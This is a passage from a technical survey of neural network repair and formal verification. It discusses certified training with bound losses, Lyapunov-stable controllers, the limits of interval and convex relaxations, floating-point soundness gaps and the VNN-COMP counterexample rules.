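The last two terms cancel, so g is 1/4 whatever w is, and the loss at a stored point does not depend on w, even with a training margin. But for x between −1 and 1, the interval bound is 1/4 − w. This is −3/4 at w = 1, and the bound loss falls as w falls. Training on this loss brings it to 0 at w = 1/4, where the verifier proves the property and the slack has dropped from 1 to 1/4.

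Preciado works toward the same goal indirectly by coupling the training margin to the verifier's requirement, but the loss then has no term that discourages slack.

Training with the bound loss requires a verifier whose bounds have gradients. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues explain that the verifier computes its linear bounds with standard operations such as matrix multiplication, so the bounds are differentiable with respect to the network's weights. They describe this as a practical advantage over solvers like dReal.

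### Splitting boxes during training

A single box covering the whole region usually gives a very loose bound, and training on it may be hopeless. In the one-parameter example, no θ could pass when the slack was 1.1θ. If each split halves the slack, a proof becomes possible:

| Splits | Slack | Smallest θ the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1θ | none |
| 1 | 0.55θ | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.275θ | 1.38 |
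| 3 | 0.1375θ | 1.16 |

More splitting lets training stay closer to the best solution, θ = 1.

The tutorial describes how to do this during training. The training data are boxes that together cover the region. If training fails to push a box's bound above 0, the method splits the box and trains on the pieces instead. The loss can also include a term for counterexamples, which are easier to find in small boxes. ProRepair, described earlier, similarly splits its region between rounds, but it retrains only on counterexamples.

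### Comparison with counterexample training

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated pendulums, vehicles and drones. They trained a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function V. The property to verify is that wherever V is below a threshold, V falls by at least a fixed fraction in the next step and the system stays inside the region under study. If this holds, the system settles from every starting state where V is below the threshold, and these states form the region of attraction.

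Training could satisfy this property by shrinking the region of attraction to almost nothing, so an extra loss term penalises regions that are too small, much as J keeps a repaired network useful.

Training began with between 12,000 and 58,000 boxes. After 100 steps, it started halving every unproved box after each pass through the data, cutting along whichever input variable gave the lowest loss. The loss included a margin of 0.0001 and a lightly weighted counterexample term. α,β-CROWN then verified the network, starting either from scratch or from the boxes that training had produced.

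The table compares certified training with a counterexample-guided method that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. In each cell with an arrow, the first figure is for the counterexample-guided method and the second is for certified training.

| System (number of inputs) | Training time | Verification from scratch | Verification from training boxes | Growth in region's volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
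| Pendulum (2) | 8.4 → 1.7 min | 33 → 12 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Path tracking (2) | 12.4 → 3.3 min | 39 → 19 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, partly observed (4) | 7.3 → 11.8 min | 94 → 49 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Quadrotor (6) | 8.1 min → 1.5 h | 1.1 h → 144 s | 49 s | 16.5 times |
| Quadrotor, partly observed (8) | 7.5 min → 2.0 h | 8.9 h → over 12 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

Certified training gave a larger proved region in every case. When there are many inputs, the growth in volume makes the improvement look larger than it is. In eight dimensions, a region 1.9 times as wide along every axis has about 164 times the volume.

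The time savings are less consistent. For the six-input quadrotor, certified training added more time than it saved in verification, so the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the eight-input version, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8, but only because the verifier reused the training boxes; when it started from scratch, it reached its 12-hour limit. The verifier also had to prove a much larger region than in the comparison run. Shi and colleagues did not compare networks with regions of equal size, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the speed-up comes from the loss alone. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports a more modest gain, with a quadrotor model that is five times as fast to verify.

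Certified training did not remove the need for a final search. On the three largest systems, 4% to 6% of the boxes were still unproved when training ended. The verifier then proved all of them, but for the eight-input quadrotor it had to examine 2.7 billion pieces. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that verification can still fail after training, and suggest training further when it does. They also note that they tested only low-dimensional systems. The controllers had just eight neurons in each hidden layer.

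Starting from a controller that almost works can also improve on plain counterexample training, without bounds in the loss. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Their method first trains the controller using simulated paths and points from inside and outside the estimated region of attraction, then trains it on counterexamples. It produced regions of attraction at least five times as large as those of earlier methods.

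### What certifiability costs

Computing bounds for millions of boxes is slow. On the two quadrotors, certified training took 11 and 16 times as long as counterexample training. Wei and colleagues' attempt to train a database index on bounds was also much slower than their original loop.

The larger concern is that training for certification can make networks less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained so that small changes to the pixels provably cannot change the answer. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Part of this gap may reflect a stricter test, since researchers usually count a robust network's answer as a success only if it is both correct and provably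 stable. But certified networks also do worse on unmodified images.

The two-neuron example suggests why. If the rest of the network also uses w for something valuable, cutting w from 1 to 1/4 does harm, even though the property already held when w was 1.

A common compromise is to mix the two losses. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes one version that replaces the bound with

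(1 − α) · g(θ, x) + α · L(θ, B),

where x is the worst point that a falsifier finds in the box and α is between 0 and 1. In the example, this equals 1/4 − αw. With α = 1/2, training can stop at w = 1/2 instead of 1/4. The interval bound is then −1/4, so a single pass still fails, but splitting the right half of the region into two pieces completes the proof. At w = 1, it took four pieces. The mixed loss thus changes the network less and leaves more work for the verifier.

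Some methods train on bounds that are not valid for the whole box. SABR, for example, computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around a suspected violation. This is safe because the final verifier computes its own valid bounds. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that compares these methods after tuning each with equal care, found that reducing the bounds' influence on training in a clever way is crucial, especially when the boxes are large.

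Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy mattered most, while a method that adds the two losses gave stronger guarantees.

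De Palma reduced this drawback by using a teacher, a network trained only on counterexamples. The new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal features while a mixed loss keeps it verifiable. It had far better certified robustness than its teacher. De Palma found that the method works only if the teacher already resists attacks, so in repair, the original network would be a suitable teacher only if it met that condition.

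It is unclear how much of this carries over to repair. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and must be robust around every image, whereas many repair tasks involve a few inputs and one property. In the control experiments, certified training enlarged the proved region, so that measure showed no loss.

### Tighter bounds can train worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that networks trained with tighter straight-line bounds did not consistently beat those trained with plain intervals, even in certified robustness. This is surprising because tighter bounds distort the network less.

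One explanation is that tighter bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to u, and the verifier bounds the output from below with either the line 0 or the line x, whichever encloses less area. It uses 0 when u is below 1 and x when u is above 1, so the lower bound on the output jumps from 0 to −1 as u passes 1. The gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval lower bound stays at 0 throughout.

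*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of training with tight bounds to sharp bends in the loss and its sensitivity to small changes, which create many poor local minima. It smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which makes tight bounds usable in training. But Kaulen and colleagues report that the best current methods for image classifiers still rely on intervals.

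The paradox doesn't always hold. Shi and colleagues trained successfully with straight-line bounds, using intervals only for the hidden layers. The small boxes may have helped, because few ReLUs have inputs that can be either positive or negative within a small box, and the straight-line bounds are exact for the rest.

A loop can also train with interval bounds, which give a smoother loss, and then verify with linear bounds and splitting.

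### Which functions have certifiable networks?

An earlier theorem, summarised by Hwang and colleagues, is encouraging for interval bounds. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network approximates the function so well that its interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range.

That theorem assumes exact real numbers. Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, there is a network whose interval bounds exactly match the function's minimum and maximum on every box with coordinates between −1 and 1. So if an ideal classifier is robust, there is a network that computes the same function and can be proved robust using interval bounds.

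However, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a simple task that no real-valued ReLU network can pass. The data are three points on a line. The output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2, and it must keep the right sign at every distance r below 1 from each point. The function 1 − |x| does this. As a ReLU network, it is

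1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

For x between −r and r, the true minimum is 1 − r, but the interval bound is 1 − 2r, so intervals can prove the right sign only for r below 1/2. For some other networks the proof works at larger r, but for every network it fails at some r below 1. Because the output is continuous, it must be 0 at −1 and 1, and Mirman and colleagues prove that the interval bounds also include 0 on some smaller interval strictly between −1 and 1.

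This is compatible with the positive theorems. For a fixed radius such as 0.9, some network passes, because its output can stay well above 0 on that interval. No single network can pass at every radius below 1, because its true minimum approaches 0 as the radius approaches 1, leaving no room for slack. This limit does not apply to floating-point networks, because they have finitely many inputs and their output can jump from positive to negative between neighbouring numbers.

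Existence theorems also leave the network's design open, whereas repair normally keeps the original layers. Mirman and colleagues show that this matters, using nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels of 1 and −1. The network must output the label at each point and keep its sign up to a distance of 0.5. The regions around neighbouring points are 1 apart, so the task is easy, and a correct ReLU network with one hidden layer exists. Yet interval analysis cannot certify any such network on this task, however wide it is.

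Straight-line bounds also have limits. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied verifiers that approximate each neuron separately. They showed that for certain simple functions of several inputs, even the most precise of these verifiers cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the function.

For example, a network can compute the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1 as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that bounding the ReLU by itself gives an upper bound of 1.5. A verifier that also relates the ReLU's output to x₂ gets exactly 1.

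The impossibility result concerns exact bounds on every possible box, which a repair task may not need. If the only requirement is that the output f stay at or below 1, replacing f with 1 − max(0, 1 − f) guarantees this, and even interval analysis can prove it.

Some slack remains even when a method considers neurons jointly. Mao and colleagues proved that for any fixed method of this kind and any error size, some ReLU network produces an error at least that large. Such a method replaces the set of values a layer can output with a convex set, which can include values the layer never outputs. In one example, a layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint, where the rest of the network gives 0, although the network's true minimum is 1. A version of the result holds for sigmoid and tanh networks,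 and the proofs are computer-checked. But the theorem only shows that networks with large errors exist, and training might avoid them.

### When no acceptable network can pass

However long it runs, a repair loop can succeed only if at least one network with the permitted design satisfies the property, performs well enough, and has bounds tight enough for the verifier to certify the property.

In the nine-point task with one hidden layer and an interval verifier, retraining may remove every real violation in the first few rounds. After that, every check is inconclusive. Better counterexamples and larger margins cannot help, because they only change which of the available networks the loop produces, and none of them would pass. The same is true of the monotonicity check described earlier that bounds the two runs separately.

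If the bound loss stays above 0 during certified training, a certifiable network may not exist, but training may also be stuck in a local minimum or J may have too much weight. Certified training does not show which of these is the cause. The impossibility theorems cover only special cases, so they rarely determine whether a certifiable network exists for a particular repair.

Changing the verifier, the network's design or the way the property is written can help. For 1 − |x|, a single split at x = 0 raises the interval bound from 1 − 2r to 1 − r, which is exact and proves the property at every radius below 1. Mao and colleagues also prove that branch and bound never needs more pieces in the worst case with the strongest layer-by-layer bounds than with single-neuron bounds, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. They suggest using the stronger bounds in training too, but leave practical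 algorithms to future work.

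## What remains unproved when regions are left out or numbers are rounded?

A loop that leaves part of the region out of verification proves nothing about the network there. Even in the rest of the region, the proof may not apply to the deployed network, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Both gaps differ from a violation tolerance, which weakens the property by a known amount at every input.

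### Leaving out a ball around the resting state

Stability proofs often leave out the resting state and the region around it because the required decrease shrinks to 0 there. Suppose a system's only variable, x, changes at the rate −x, and its Lyapunov function is V = x². V falls at the rate 2x², so a verifier with a slack of 0.0002 cannot prove the decrease when x is within 0.01 of rest. If the loop checks only points at least 0.15 from rest, V falls at a rate of at least 0.045 and the same verifier succeeds.

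*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) uses the same method for systems that switch between several sets of equations, such as a pendulum whose damping can change. Its loop trains one Lyapunov function for each set of equations and requires the value to drop at every switch. The solver dReal then checks the conditions everywhere outside a ball around the resting state. Leaving out the ball avoids numerical problems such as underflow, where a number is too small for the computer to represent. The ball has a radius of 0.15 in regions of radius 3, and 0.5 in regions of radius 6. *Hyperlyve* leaves out only a tiny box.

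A proof that leaves out a region around the resting state doesn't show that the system converges to that state. Suppose x changes at the rate x(0.01 − x²), with the resting state at 0. V = x² falls whenever x is more than 0.1 from 0, so a check that V decreases succeeds if it leaves out a ball of radius 0.15 around 0. But the system settles at 0.1 or −0.1, and reaches 0 only if it starts there. Ruling out this kind of behavior in a given system would require a separate analysis of its equations near the resting state.

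Huang and colleagues conclude that every path eventually enters the excluded ball and remains there, but their conditions don't guarantee this. For example, if V = x² + 4y² and the ball has radius 0.15 around the origin, V is 0.09 at the top of the ball, where x = 0 and y = 0.15. V is only 0.084 at x = 0.29, y = 0, which is well outside the ball. A path can therefore leave the ball at the top and travel almost 0.3 from the origin while V falls the whole way. V may rise again inside the ball, so the path could repeat this forever. A path could also leave the region under study before it reaches the ball, unless it starts in a level set of V that lies entirely inside the region.

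A more careful rule uses a small ball inside a larger one and requires three things:

1. Outside the large ball, V is at least some positive number α.
2. Inside the small ball, V is at most some β that is less than α.
3. Outside the small ball, V falls at no less than some fixed positive rate.

A path that starts in the small ball can then never leave the large one, because V would have to rise from at most β to at least α where the conditions require it to fall. In the example, V reaches 0.09 in the small ball, so the large ball must have a radius above 0.3. The path may leave the small ball, but it must keep returning. This guarantee is called ε-stability, where ε is the radius of the large ball. All three conditions can hold with a margin, so a δ-complete solver can prove them if δ is small enough.

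### Choosing the certified region during verification

Another way to keep paths from escaping is to leave out a level set of V instead of a ball. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves out all points where V is at most c₁, and claims nothing about paths that start where V is above c₂. The verifier must prove that V falls everywhere in the band between c₁ and c₂, and that no path can leave through the sides of the training region. Every path that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the set where V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, because leaving would require V to rise through the band. As before, the proof doesn't show that the path converges to the resting state.

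Training can leave small violations near both edges of the band. Earlier methods found suitable thresholds by repeating the whole verification with different values. The new procedure adjusts them during a single run:

1. Compute bounds on V and its rate of change for a batch of boxes, and remove the boxes that pass.
2. Search the box with the worst bound for a real violation.
3. If there is one, move the nearer threshold just past the value of V at that point, so that the violation is outside the band.
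4. Split the unproved boxes and repeat.

The band only shrinks, so boxes that have passed never need another check. The run succeeds when no boxes remain and fails if the thresholds meet.

Suppose the band initially runs from V = 0.1 to V = 0.9. Violations at V = 0.12 and V = 0.85 shrink it only slightly. A violation at V = 0.45 would then raise c₁ to just above 0.45. Once V falls below that value along a path, the proof would show only that it stays below. The network still has all three violations, but the claim no longer covers them.

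The published procedure moves a threshold only when it finds a real violation. It keeps splitting undecided boxes, so it can run for a very long time. A loop with a time limit could instead lower c₂ until every undecided box lies outside the band. The smaller claim would be valid because the verifier has already proved everything that remains in the band.

The strength of the evidence varied with the size of the system. The last column compares the region's average volume with that of the best earlier method.

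| System | Variables | Evidence | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small test problems | 2 | Formal proof | 2.3 to 6 times |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Formal proof | 330 times |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | An attack found no violation | 380 times |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | An attack found no violation | 150,000 times |
| Ducted fan | 6 | An attack found no violation | No earlier result |
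| Full quadrotor | 12 | Simulated paths all settled | No earlier result |

The paper summarises these gains as 5 to 150,000 times, but its results table includes gains as low as 2.3 times, and the largest gain is for a region without a formal proof. The comparison is also inexact because the earlier methods used discrete-time models.

Formal verification took three to four seconds for each two-variable problem, while dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. Verifying the cart took 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of verification covered only a thin band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001. This proves that a path starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set, but not that it gets closer to rest. For the full quadrotor, attacks often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition after training, although more than a million simulated paths all settled. Both results can be true because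 a system can settle even if V sometimes rises.

Shrinking the region suits stability proofs, where finding a large region is part of the task, but a repair property usually fixes the region in advance. In the one-parameter example, where g(θ, x) = θ − x, a network with θ = 0.95 meets the property up to x = 0.95, but a verifier with a slack of 0.1 can prove this only up to x = 0.85. If the property covers inputs up to 1, something else has to ensure safe behaviour above 0.85.

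### Certificates that list undecided boxes

A verifier that reaches its time limit can return a partial certificate, which lists the boxes where it has proved the property and those where it hasn't. The certificate guarantees the property only in the proved boxes.

The share of the region's volume that is proved can be a misleading summary of such a certificate. In a five-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube with sides of 0.25 takes up 0.25⁵ of the volume, which is less than 0.1%. A certificate could therefore cover 99.9% of the volume and still leave out a cube that spans a quarter of every input's range. The share can also be low even when the unproved part is thin. If the verifier leaves out only a strip of width 0.05 along each face, the proved part has sides of 0.9 and fills just 59% of the cube.

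Volume also doesn't reflect which inputs actually occur. In the pendulum experiment, the ball that Huang and colleagues left out fills only 0.25% of the region, but a working controller brings every path into it. For a network that processes customer records, most real inputs might fall in a few small boxes. Counting the recorded inputs that fall in undecided boxes would be more informative than measuring volume, although future inputs may differ and an attacker can choose unusual ones. Volume is the right measure only when the property is about volume, as with the Bloom filter of Wei and colleagues.

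One way to use a partial certificate is to run the network only on inputs in proved boxes and pass all others to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a person. The combined system meets the property if the fallback meets it on the undecided boxes.

This doesn't work automatically for properties that compare two inputs. Suppose a network computes f(t) = t, the verifier has proved it increasing for t up to 0.5, and a fallback returns 0 for all larger t. Each part is non-decreasing by itself, but the combined output falls from 0.5 to 0 as t passes 0.5.

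### Correcting outputs at run time

If a property concerns only one run of the network, a program can often check each output before using it. For example, it can check the ACAS Xu property about "clear of conflict" from the inputs and scores, and change the scores if they violate it. This check doesn't need a verifier and works whether or not the repair loop finished.

Monotonicity is harder to enforce, because one output doesn't show whether a different input would have violated the property. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) solve this in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* by searching for the relevant inputs at prediction time. To ensure that predicted house prices never fall as the number of rooms increases, their method returns the highest price the network predicts for the same house with that many rooms or fewer. They call this the upper envelope.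 The lower envelope is the lowest price the network predicts for that many rooms or more.

| Rooms | Network's prediction | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 260 | 260 | 240 |
| 4 | 240 | 260 | 240 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The upper envelope cannot fall as rooms are added, because the search for a larger house includes every option in the search for a smaller one. This holds for any network without retraining.

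When several inputs must be monotonic, the search has to vary them together. Suppose two inputs can each be 0 or 1, and the network outputs 5 when both are 0 and 0 otherwise. Searching one input at a time raises the output to 5 when exactly one input is 1. When both are 1, it checks only points where the network outputs 0, so the corrected output drops to 0. A joint search also checks the point where both inputs are 0, so the corrected output stays at 5.

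Holding one input fixed makes the search much easier. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, the correction added a few seconds to each prediction, whereas finding the worst pair of inputs for a single feature took 48 minutes. The correction had little effect on accuracy. For fuel consumption, the mean squared error was 9.33 before correction and between 9.19 and 9.63 after it, depending on which features had to be monotonic.

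Sivaraman and colleagues also ran a retraining loop that added counterexamples to the training data. This reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by an average of 62%, and in some cases removed all of them, but it gave no guarantee for other inputs. Retraining also made the predictions more accurate, so they recommend retraining first and then applying the envelope.

A few seconds per prediction may be acceptable for a loan application, but not for a database lookup or a flight controller. Prediction time also grows with the size of the network. If a query reaches a time limit, the correct envelope value remains unknown, so timeouts are now a problem during use instead of training. A monotonic prediction can also still be wrong. If the network mistakenly predicts 900 for a house with two rooms, the upper envelope is at least 900 for every version of that house with more rooms.

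### When the deployed network rounds its numbers

A property can hold for a network over the real numbers and fail when a computer runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a sigmoid. SoftSign computes x/(|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises over the real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029.

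The error comes mostly from the denominator. It should rise by the same 0.0000029 as the numerator, but the numbers just above 16 that the computer can represent are about 0.0000019 apart. The exact result lies halfway between two of them, and the computer rounds it up, so the denominator rises by 0.0000038 and the fraction falls slightly.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. The same weights can therefore give different outputs on different machines. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier's bounds can hold for the network in exact arithmetic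 but not for a deployed version, and none of the verifiers they tested covered every possible deployment.

Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't extend the proof to the deployed network, because the proof would still be about the real-valued network. For interval bounds, Szász and colleagues show that a proof carries over if the deployment always uses one known order of operations and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules.

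How often rounding matters in practice depends on the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. It certifies that changing an image by up to a given amount cannot alter the network's answer. For three normally trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates, but only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary digital images found none at the sizes researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3.

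Murray then altered the weights to produce large rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for test images could now be shown to be false at the normal sizes. The certifier could not distinguish these networks from the originals, because they behaved almost identically in exact arithmetic.

The remedy is to bound the rounding error and prove that much extra margin. If rounding changes g by at most ρ at every input, a proof that g ≥ ρ over the real numbers guarantees g ≥ 0 for the deployed network. Training with a margin is not enough without this proof. The best solution in the one-parameter example, θ = 1, has no margin, so any rounding error in the wrong direction breaks the property.

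Murray developed a certifier that works this way. It takes milliseconds per input and lost few certificates on most of the models tested. It lost more on CIFAR-10 images, but comparing the network with a high-precision version before deployment recovered most of them. The method's proofs are machine-checked, but the program that applies them is not.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 such problems, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. A repair loop that relied on them would usually receive no verdict and sometimes a wrong one.

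Rounding can also stall a loop. Suppose an exact verifier finds an input where g = −10⁻⁹, but the training program computes g = 0 there. The training loss is then 0, so the loop stalls just as it does on a false violation. A training margin larger than the rounding error prevents this.

### How the verification competition judges borderline counterexamples

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, has to decide whether a reported counterexample is real despite these rounding differences. Before 2026, it accepted counterexamples that met the required conditions within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance could change the problem, so that "proved" and "violated" both counted as correct answers to the same query.

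In the one-parameter example with θ = 1.00005, the lowest value of g for x between 0 and 1 is 0.00005, so the property holds. One verifier proves it, but another reports a violation at x = 1.00008, where g = −0.00003. This input is outside the region, but would count as inside with a tolerance of 0.0001. The violation is therefore real for a slightly larger region, but it doesn't disprove the original property.

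The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. If it does so only when allowed an absolute error of 10⁻⁴, it goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". For the example, the rules work as follows:

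| θ | Reported x | Computed g | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 | Correct |
| 1.00005 | 1 | 0.00005 | Correct with tolerance |
| 1.00005 | 1.00008 | −0.00003 | Rejected, because x is outside the region |
| 1.00005 | 0.9 | 0.10005 | Rejected, because the property holds there |

A counterexample in the tolerance class earns full points, but the organisers no longer treat it as an established violation, so it doesn't count as evidence against a verifier that reported a proof. In the second row, a tool that proved the property and a tool that reported x = 1 would both score.

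The output check still depends on how the chosen environment rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could change class if the network ran in a different environment. Using fixed software versions makes the competition's decisions repeatable, but the network may still compute different outputs when deployed in another environment.

A repair loop can use the same distinction. It shouldn't record a point in the tolerance class as a real counterexample, but it can still train on the point using a margin larger than the tolerance, as it can with a δ-complete solver's false counterexamples.
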